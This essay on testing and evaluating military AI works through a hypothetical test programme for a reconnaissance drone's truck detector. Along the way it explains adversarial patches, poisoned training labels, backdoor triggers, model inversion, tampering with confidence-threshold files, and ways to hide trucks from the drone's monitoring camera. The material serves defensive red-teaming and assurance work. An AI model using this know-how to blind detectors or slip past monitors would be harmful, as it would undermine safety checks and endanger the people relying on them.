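Hegseth argued in January 2026 that, in a race over military AI, moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI. GAO figures give this argument some support. In June 2025 the department expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. A drone that takes that long may carry a detector trained on vehicles the enemy no longer uses.

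Testing gets some of the blame for delays, often unfairly. GAO describes it as a warning, since programmes often start with unrealistic plans and tests later reveal the problems. But GAO's auditors also found faults in how the department tests. Air Force officials told them that programmes traditionally did not see a problem until testers had signed the final report. GAO largely agrees with the advocates of speed that testers should join earlier, share results sooner and use more simulation. It made 13 recommendations, of which the department fully accepted seven and rejected one.

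Updating models quickly can also be a defence, as Schuyler Moore's concern about tyres on bombers suggests. A long approval process for every update would give the enemy more time to exploit new camouflage.

How much testing is worth the delay depends largely on how long an attack would go unnoticed. Suppose that repairing a flaw takes the same time whether testers find it before the drone enters service or soldiers find it afterwards. Early discovery then saves only the period in which the enemy would have exploited the flaw without anyone noticing. The longest delay worth accepting for a test is roughly

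T = p · d · w · U

Here p is the chance that the detector has a flaw the enemy will find and use, d is the chance that the test reveals it, and U is how long the flaw would go unnoticed in the field. The weight w is how bad a month with a deceived drone is relative to a month with no drone. It is 1 if the two are equally bad, and more than 1 if a false map is worse than no map.

For example, if p = 0.4, d = 0.5, w = 1 and U = 3 months, the test is worth a delay of 0.6 months, or about 18 days. If false reports are three times as harmful as none (w = 3), it is worth a delay of nearly two months. But if the unit would notice the attack within two weeks (with w = 1), the test is worth a delay of only about three days, and it makes sense to field the drone and fix it later.

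The case for fast deployment is therefore strongest when units monitor their systems closely, so the three officials who did not know about monitoring should concern advocates of speed as well as their critics. A hidden truck triggers no alarm and the map still looks normal, so U could be long. The argument is weakest for a backdoor, because an enemy could save it for the first day of an offensive, when even one day of false reports might decide the outcome.

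The formula also assumes that testing delays everything. If the old detector stays in use while testers attack the new one, the department loses only the improvement the new version would bring during the delay. It can also give a new model to a few units first, or use it only for tasks where an error does little harm. These options make the choice between speed and testing less stark than either side tends to suggest.

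### A bill to require testing by law

On 8 June 2026, three days after NSPM-11, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would write much of this policy into law. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697; U.S. Senate, 2026) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The bill's most important test provision would require realistic developmental and operational testing of every covered weapon, however the department buys it and whether or not it is on the oversight list. This would include the roughly 95 fast-track programmes if their products are covered weapons. A board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive this one. The test requirements also make no exception for reinforcement learning or generative AI, so AI pilots on armed aircraft would need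 the same testing.

Several provisions deal with attacks:

- Tests must show that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt.
- The department's chief AI officer must issue test guidance that includes a red-team assessment under realistic conditions.
- A weapon that already has approval would need a new review if the enemy's expected countermeasures changed materially.
- The operational test office must keep a central record of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour.

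The central record could be especially useful. If a patch fools one drone, the testers of every other drone whose software started from the same public network would want to know. The new reviews would be more burdensome. An enemy can change its camouflage every week, and if "materially" covered each change, the reviews could delay the updates meant to counter it. The bill partly accounts for this by also requiring tests to confirm that developers can quickly retrain the weapon's software on new data.

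The bill places the red-team assessment in guidance and sets no minimum standard for it, so a weak assessment might still satisfy the law. It is also unclear whether the unarmed reconnaissance drone would count as a semi-autonomous weapon. The definition includes finding, tracking and pointing out targets, but only as functions of a weapon system. Lawyers could argue over whether a drone that sends coordinates to an artillery battery is part of one.

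The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but a panel's approval does not make them law. If enacted, Schiff's bill would have the operational test office set standards, approve test plans and run the incident record for a much larger group of weapons. To do this work, the office would need Congress to restore at least some of the staff it lost in 2025.

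## A worked test programme for a reconnaissance drone

An army that wants to buy 200 of the small reconnaissance drones could test them in nine stages. This programme is hypothetical, and its thresholds and results are invented except where a source is named. The drone searches a valley road ahead of a convoy, and a truck on the road typically stays in view for ten seconds, or 50 images. A "pass" is one flight past one truck. The drone misses the truck if the truck never appears on the operator's map.

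| Stage | Question | Measure | Result that stops the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis | Which wrong commands could cause a serious loss? | Share of them with a safeguard or a planned test | Any with neither |
| 2. Threat model | Which enemies must the drone withstand? | Share of plausible attacks with a test assigned | No intelligence officer will endorse the list |
| 3. Contract | Will testers get the data and the model? | Whether they can rebuild the detector from the delivery | No training data or no parameters |
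| 4. Data and model checks | Has anyone tampered with the detector, and what would a captured copy reveal? | Poisoned images, working triggers, reconstructed images | A trigger that works on a real vehicle, or poison that nobody can trace |
| 5. Digital attacks | How much effort does it take to blind the detector? | Detection rate at each level of access and effort | Below 50% for an attacker without the model |
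| 6. Simulation and bench tests | Does a blinded detector spoil the mission? | Trucks missing from the map | A cheap attack hides trucks and no safeguard would catch it |
| 7. Range trials | Does the same happen outdoors? | Missed trucks, with controls | Two misses in 93 passes without an attack, or an attacker without the model hides the truck in half of 20 repeat passes |
| 8. Monitor and fallback | Does anyone notice in time? | Warnings within ten seconds, false alarms | Fewer than 40 warnings in 50 planted failures |
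| 9. Retesting | Is the new version at least as safe? | The same measures, with old and new attacks | An old attack works again |

When testing stops, the developers fix the fault and the testers repeat the stage. The cheap stages come first so that a serious fault turns up before anyone pays for a test range.

### Losses and hazards

The programme starts with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), because it shows which of the detector's errors matter. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, explain how it found 50 further safety issues in the flight-test case. The aircraft was an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet that neural networks flew in July 2023. The analysts did not try to predict what the networks would do. They assumed that the networks could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around them would cope. Three of their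 findings apply to almost any autonomous aircraft:

- Software limited each steering command to a safe range, but commands that were safe separately could be dangerous together. A series of growing swings could also get through.
- An automatic cut-off disabled the networks at certain altitudes and speeds. Nobody could easily change those limits, so the only way to test the cut-off was to fly to the real ones.
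- The remote pilot had no direct sign of whether a network was flying the aircraft. "Autonomy mode" could be on when no network was in control.

The sessions took 11 days, including training. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design, because by the flight tests the team could fix some problems only by adding procedures. The results depend on who takes part, so the drone's sessions should include operators and someone who attacks AI systems professionally.

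The analysts assume that the drone's detector can miss any vehicle at any time. Under that assumption, the most dangerous command is the operator telling the convoy that the road is clear when a truck is parked on it. An adversarial patch could cause this, and so could a map that shows a road the drone never searched the same way as one where it searched and found nothing. This ambiguity resembles the XQ-58A pilot's problem. The map's designers can fix it with little work, if they hear about it early, by giving roads three colours for "searched", "not searched" and "detector not trusted".

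### The threat model

From here the programme broadly follows a red-team method from Sandia National Laboratories. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) sets it out in eight steps. The team agrees the scope and the threat model, recruits its members, gathers information, finds the points where an attacker could affect the learned component, assesses the weaknesses, exploits them, works out the effect on the mission, and writes a report. The team's members should be independent of the developers and of the unit that wants the system, so that reporting bad news cannot harm their careers.

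| Enemy | Wants to | Has | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck crew | Hide trucks | No knowledge of the model | Paint, netting, tarpaulins |
| Decoy maker | Waste the drone's battery | A guess at what it looks for | Plywood shapes on the ground |
| Laboratory | Hide trucks | The public network that the developers started from | Printed patterns on trucks |
| Laboratory with a captured drone | Hide trucks, learn what the training images show | The compressed model and its settings | Printed patterns on trucks |
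| Labelling contractor | Hide trucks on a chosen day | Images and labels | Labels, and possibly images |
| Intruder | Blind every drone at once | Access to the update channel | The model file and its settings |

The programme should plan from the start for the enemy to have a full copy of the model, even though encrypting the model file might delay this. Testers often treat this as an unlikely worst case, but if the enemy recovers a working drone on one mission in 100, it will more likely than not have a copy after 69 missions, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 50%. An army with 200 drones could fly that many missions in a day.

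### What the contract has to secure

Smith and colleagues rate how much an assessment needs each kind of access. "Critical" means that testers cannot satisfactorily complete the relevant part of the assessment without it. Overall, they give this rating to the training data, the evaluation data, the source code, the trained model, the deployed model, the rest of the system and the environment it works in. They rate documents and interviews with the developers only "medium", so these are the least useful items on the list for a supplier to offer.

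They also rate access to end users as low or medium. That seems too low for this drone, because the operator may be the only person who can notice that the detector has failed. The contract should therefore provide operators for the trials as well.

A delivery can look complete but lack something important, such as the script that resizes the images. The testers check for this by retraining the detector from the supplied data and code. If the supplier's version scores an F1 of 94 on the test images and the retrained one scores 93, the delivery is probably complete, but if the retrained one scores 80, something is missing. The contract should require the same delivery for every later version, because access to the first version is little help in testing later ones.

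### Checking the data and the model

The testers audit a sample of images from every source, run a screening tool over the rest, and scan both the original model and the compressed file for hidden triggers. An alarm from the scan may well be false, so it does not stop the programme by itself. Instead, the testers print the suspected trigger and put it on a truck. They stop the programme if the detector misses the truck with the trigger on it but still finds the truck with a plain square of the same size.

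Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to change the model. Settings such as the threshold for taking an action often sit in a separate file. Raising the drone's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 could stop it from reporting many trucks without changing any of the model's parameters. The signature check on the model must therefore cover the settings file too.

A captured detector might also reveal what it learned from. Model inversion is an attack that uses a model to reconstruct images resembling its training data. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, automated a test for it:

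1. Run an inversion attack to make a set of images for each class. Ten per class gave much the same results as 100.
2. Have a separate classifier, trained on other images, name the class of each one. Its accuracy is the "quality loss".
3. Have a vision-language model describe each image, and match the descriptions to possible class names. The share of correct matches is the "feature loss".
4. Have such a model choose a label directly from the images of each class. Its accuracy is the "label loss".
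5. Train a stand-in further on the reconstructed images, and measure how well it classifies the original training data. This is the "model stealing loss".

The risk score is a weighted average of the four, here with equal weights. A score below 55% counts as low risk and one above 65% as high. On everyday photographs, one network design scored 69% and another 56%, so the choice of design affects how much information can be extracted from a captured model.

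On pictures of military vehicles in five classes, the score was only 41%, but that is less reassuring than it looks:

(14.6 + 25.8 + 100 + 23.3) / 4 ≈ 41

Random guessing among five classes would be right about 20% of the time, so an attack with a quality loss of 100% that did no better than guessing on the other three measures would score 40%. The average therefore combines one measure at its maximum with three near chance. The target model's test accuracy was only about 70%, which Shumaker and colleagues think partly explains the low score, so a more accurate detector might leak more. The score rose to 46% when they adapted the attack's tools to the real training images to imitate a very well-informed attacker.

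The drone's testers should report the four measures separately. The method was built for classifiers, so they would have to adapt it to a detector. They should also show the reconstructed images to an intelligence analyst, because a single image could reveal that the army has photographed a secret vehicle, and this may matter more to the army than the score. If an image does reveal this, the developers can leave the photographs of that vehicle out of the training data.

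### Digital attacks, scored by effort

Software can try thousands of patterns on recorded images in the time it takes to print one. According to *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), by the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), the office began its JATIC testing tools with image classification and object detection. A vehicle detector is therefore one of the easier components to find tools for. The same document lists a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions among the main problems, which is one reason the programme includes later stages.

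The testers run standard attacks first, then design attacks against whatever defence the detector has. They record how long each attack took to prepare and what access it needed. The results might look like this.

| What the attacker has | Effort | Best attack found | Images in which the detector finds the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | No attack | 90% |
| No knowledge of the model | 1 day | Plain tarpaulin | 75% |
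| Public starting network | 4 person-weeks | Printed patch | 60% |
| Captured drone | 4 person-weeks | Printed patch | 55% |
| Captured drone | 16 person-weeks | Printed patch | 40% |

The detector passes this stage because no attacker without the model reduced the detection rate below 50%. Stopping after any successful white-box attack would end nearly every programme. The last two rows still matter because detection was falling as the team put in more work. Nobody knows what 50 person-weeks would achieve, so 40% is only the lowest rate found so far.

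### From missed images to missed trucks

The drone's tracker puts a truck on the map once the detector has found it in at least three of five successive images. If each image is an independent chance with probability d, the probability of starting a track from five images is

T = 10·d³·(1 − d)² + 5·d⁴·(1 − d) + d⁵

There are 10 ways to choose which three images contain a detection, and 5 ways to choose which four do. Tracking falls by less than detection when the loss in detection is small, and by more when the loss is larger. When the tarpaulin lowers detection (d) from 90% to 75%, tracking (T) falls only from 99% to 90%. A further drop in detection from 60% to 40% cuts tracking from 68% to 32%.

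Five images take one second, and the truck is in view for ten seconds, so the drone gets ten attempts to put it on the map. If the attempts were independent and each had a 32% chance of success, the drone would map the truck 98% of the time, and the captured-drone patch would hardly matter.

But images of a patched truck are not independent, since successive images show the patch from nearly the same angle and in the same light. In the extreme case, the patch hides the truck in every image on 60% of passes and in no image on the other 40%. The average detection rate is still 40%, but the chance of a track is now 40% after one second and the same after ten.

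| | Track after 1 second | Track after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent images | 32% | 98% |
| Patch works for a whole pass or not at all | 40% | 40% |

The average detection rate alone does not distinguish these cases. Testers should therefore run whole simulated passes through the detector, tracker and planner, and count the trucks that never reach the map. A possible remedy is a second pass from another direction, which may break the dependence when a longer look from the same direction would not.

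The Pentagon's responsible-AI checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, similarly asks whether developers have tested each component alone and then all of them together. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar system, with drone video, a YOLOv3 detector, a tracker and a map. A plot of the detector's errors showed that most were near the edges of the picture. Suppliers could share a summary like that even if they would not release the images, and this drone's planner could then turn the drone to centre a possible vehicle in the picture.

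Testers usually choose a range of conditions and assume performance changes smoothly between them. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that this assumption makes learned components look more predictable than they are. A detector might find trucks reliably from 50 m and 70 m, yet miss a patched one from 60 m, where the patch's details happen to match the camera's pixels. The guidebook therefore recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately, with testers searching for the worst case by using each result to choose the next test.

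Simulation makes such a search practical. Nine heights, 12 directions, six kinds of light and four kinds of weather give 2,592 combinations. One computer can simulate 20 passes of each in six days, at ten seconds a pass. At 20 real passes a day, the same work would take about seven years. After this coarse survey, the software tries smaller steps around the worst combinations.

The testers then connect the drone's own computer to the simulator, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. On a hot processor, the compressed model may handle only three images a second instead of five, which would give the tracker 30 images in a ten-second pass instead of 50. An attack that floods the model with false boxes may slow it further.

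Seif and colleagues want testers to combine evidence from simulations, cheap stand-in drones and field trials, but the methods for weighing that evidence still need work. A cautious rule is to use the simulator to choose which conditions to fly, and to include its success rates in the final report only if real passes in some of those conditions roughly match them.

### Range trials and what 59 passes can prove

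The range team first flies the drone past an unaltered truck repeatedly. If the drone misses a share q of trucks, the chance of no misses in n independent passes is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%. A run of 59 passes with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the drone misses fewer than 5% of trucks under those conditions. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299 passes with no misses.

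The 59-pass test often fails good drones. A drone that misses only 1% of trucks has a 45% chance of failing because it misses at least one in 59 passes. The programme therefore uses 93 passes and allows one miss. This supports the same 5% limit and raises that drone's chance of success to 76%.

Passes count as trials, but images do not. If images from the same pass have a correlation of 0.8, the 50 images are worth

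50 / (1 + 49 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. A supplier who reports 5,000 correctly processed images from 100 passes has run about 120 trials.

Neither the 5% nor the 1% limit holds against an enemy who adapts. The calculation assumes that future passes will resemble the tested ones and come up about as often, but the enemy chooses how the trucks are parked and covered. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to park and cover a truck, and 20 of them always hide it from the drone. If the ways are chosen at random, the true miss rate is 0.2%, which is within the 1% limit, and the drone has a 55% chance of completing 299 passes without a miss. But an enemy who finds one of the 20 will use it on every truck, and the drone will miss them all. More random passes would measure the 0.2% more precisely but would not show how hard those 20 are to find.

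The testers should therefore report the best attack they found, the access and effort it required, and how often it worked when they repeated it. They should also report the time spent on attacks that failed. "A team of four with a captured drone needed a month to find this patch" helps a commander more than "the drone resisted 97% of attacks", because the percentage depends mainly on how many weak attacks the team tried.

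The repeats matter because a team that tries many patches is likely to find one that seems to work by chance. Suppose a plain sheet on the roof makes the drone miss the truck 20% of the time, and the red team tries 30 patches that are no better than the sheet, with five passes each. There is an 83% chance that at least one patch will seem to hide the truck on three or more of its five passes. The team must fly its best patch again on new passes and count only the new results.

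The range plan is then:

- 93 passes with no attack;
- 39 with a plain sheet and 39 with the patch prepared on the public network, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 20% to 50%;
- 150 in which the red team tries whatever it likes and changes its attack after each day's results;
- 20 repeats of the best attack at each level of access.

With two levels of access, with and without a captured drone, this comes to 361 passes, or about 18 days at 20 a day. Suppose the drone misses one unaltered truck in 93, and the best patch made using a captured drone hides the truck in 12 of 20 repeats. The true rate for that patch could be from about 36% to 81%. The programme continues because the stopping rule applies only to enemies who don't have the model, but the commander needs to know the result.

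### Monitors and fallback

Runtime assurance adds a layer of simple, predictable software that monitors the system and can override it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes this layer as a "wrapper" that can guide the system to a safe state. It works with any algorithm, however complex, but it uses computing power and needs its own testing, and someone must define the boundary between safe and unsafe.

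Some boundaries are easy to enforce on the drone. The wrapper can turn the aircraft back when the battery is low or when it reaches the edge of its area. The wrapper's limits should be adjustable so that testers can, without risking a crash, set the minimum height to 200 m and check whether the wrapper acts, which the XQ-58A team could not easily do.

A hidden truck does not cross any boundary of this kind, so the monitor needs evidence from outside the detector, which this drone gets from a small thermal camera. If a warm object the size of a vehicle stays in the thermal image for three seconds and the detector draws no box, the monitor warns the operator. The map then marks the road "detector not trusted", the operator watches the live video, and the drone makes a second pass from another direction. If jamming has cut the link, the drone brings the recording home and the road stays uncleared.

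The testers check the monitor with a simulated backdoor, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) suggests. They train a copy of the detector to ignore any truck with a yellow square, fly it past such trucks 50 times, and count how often the monitor gives a warning within ten seconds. The operators must not know which flights use the copy.

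False alarms need as much attention. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks will do so 3.6 times an hour, and operators will soon ignore it. If the army can accept one false alarm in ten hours, no more than one check in 36,000 may be wrong. About 30 hours of ordinary flying without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that.

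A good result still covers only failures that leave the thermal image intact. An enemy who parks the truck under an insulating cover may hide it from both cameras, so the red team has to know about the monitor and attack it too.

### After each retraining

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat retraining as a modification that must be managed, and call for reassessment after every major change and at regular intervals. Repeating all nine stages every month would be impossible, so the amount of testing depends on what has changed.

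| Change | What the testers repeat |
|---|---|
| Planner or tracker code | Simulation and bench tests |
| New training images | Data and model checks, old and new digital attacks, simulation, a short range trial |
| Different public starting network | Everything from the contract's delivery onwards |
| New compression tool | Model checks, digital attacks on the compressed file, bench tests |
| Thermal camera software | Monitor tests |

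Developers can reduce retesting by keeping critical and non-critical code separate, so that changing a map colour does not require another flight trial. This separation does not help with the detector, because retraining can change every parameter.

Frequent retesting also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A detector that misses exactly 5% of trucks has a 5% chance of passing the 93-pass test. If the supplier delivers 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. The testers should therefore keep the results for all versions together. If a version passes after several have failed, they should not trust the result until that version passes again.

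The red team should repeat the old attacks on each new version and also spend a fixed amount of time, such as four person-weeks, on new ones, so that the army can compare what the same effort achieves against successive versions. Red-team testing continues once the drone is in service, because some serious failures are too rare to appear in any trial.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

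The testers now have results from audits, scans, simulations and flights, and no single number combines them. They can bring the results together in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. Kapusta and colleagues, who work mainly for the Pentagon's AI office, start from the claim that the system will do its job within its defined scope without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. The developers divide that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. They also list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false.

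| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone reports unaltered trucks | One miss in 93 passes | All the passes were on one range in summer |
| An enemy without the model cannot reliably hide a truck | No patch hid it in half of the repeats | A strong red team might need more than the time allowed |
| The detector has no backdoor | Audit, trigger scan, retraining from the delivered data | The trigger is of a kind that the scan cannot find |
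| The operator will notice a failure | At least 40 warnings in 50 planted failures | A cover hides the truck from both cameras |

The backdoor claim is the weakest because its only evidence is searches that found nothing, and comparing the claims makes this easy to see. An assurance case also connects work that different offices would otherwise do separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts while penetration testers check its software, and neither group asks whether a patch could cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

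People who want the drone in service may write the argument and choose easy defeaters, so the red team should write the defeater column. The framework sets no pass marks, so somebody with authority still has to decide whether a miss rate of up to 5% is acceptable.

### What the final report should tell a commander

Smith and colleagues want the final report to contain enough detail for others to reproduce the attacks, and to state what the team could not assess and what risk that leaves. That version is for engineers. A commander needs a page explaining whether the convoy can go if the map shows a clear road.

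The answer depends on the enemy as well as the drone. Suppose a truck is waiting on one road in five, and the drone never reports a truck that is not there. If it misses a share m of trucks, the chance that a road shown as clear has a truck on it is

0.2·m / (0.2·m + 0.8)

With no attack, m is at most about 5%, and the chance is at most about 1.2%. If every truck carries the best patch from a captured drone, m is about 60%, and the flight lowers the chance only from 20% to 13%. A commander might reasonably send the convoy in the first case and look for other evidence in the second.

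For the invented results above, the page could read:

- **What it does well.** By day, on open roads, from 60 m or lower, it reports at least 19 out of 20 unaltered trucks.
- **What defeats it.** A printed roof pattern hid a truck on 12 of 20 passes. Making it took a captured drone and 16 person-weeks. A plain tarpaulin also causes some misses.
- **What an empty map means.** Where the enemy has no captured drone, it is strong evidence of an empty road. Where it may have one, about one "clear" road in eight could still hold a truck.
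- **When to trust it less.** If a drone goes missing over enemy ground, assume that the enemy has the detector. Until a new version arrives, fly a second pass from another direction and confirm the road by other means before moving a convoy.
- **What to do after a warning.** Treat the road as unsearched, watch the video, and report the place and time so that the developers can examine the images.
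- **What nobody has tested.** Snow, night, forest roads, and a patch combined with jamming.
- **Which version this covers.** Only the detector now installed. The page expires when the next one is loaded.
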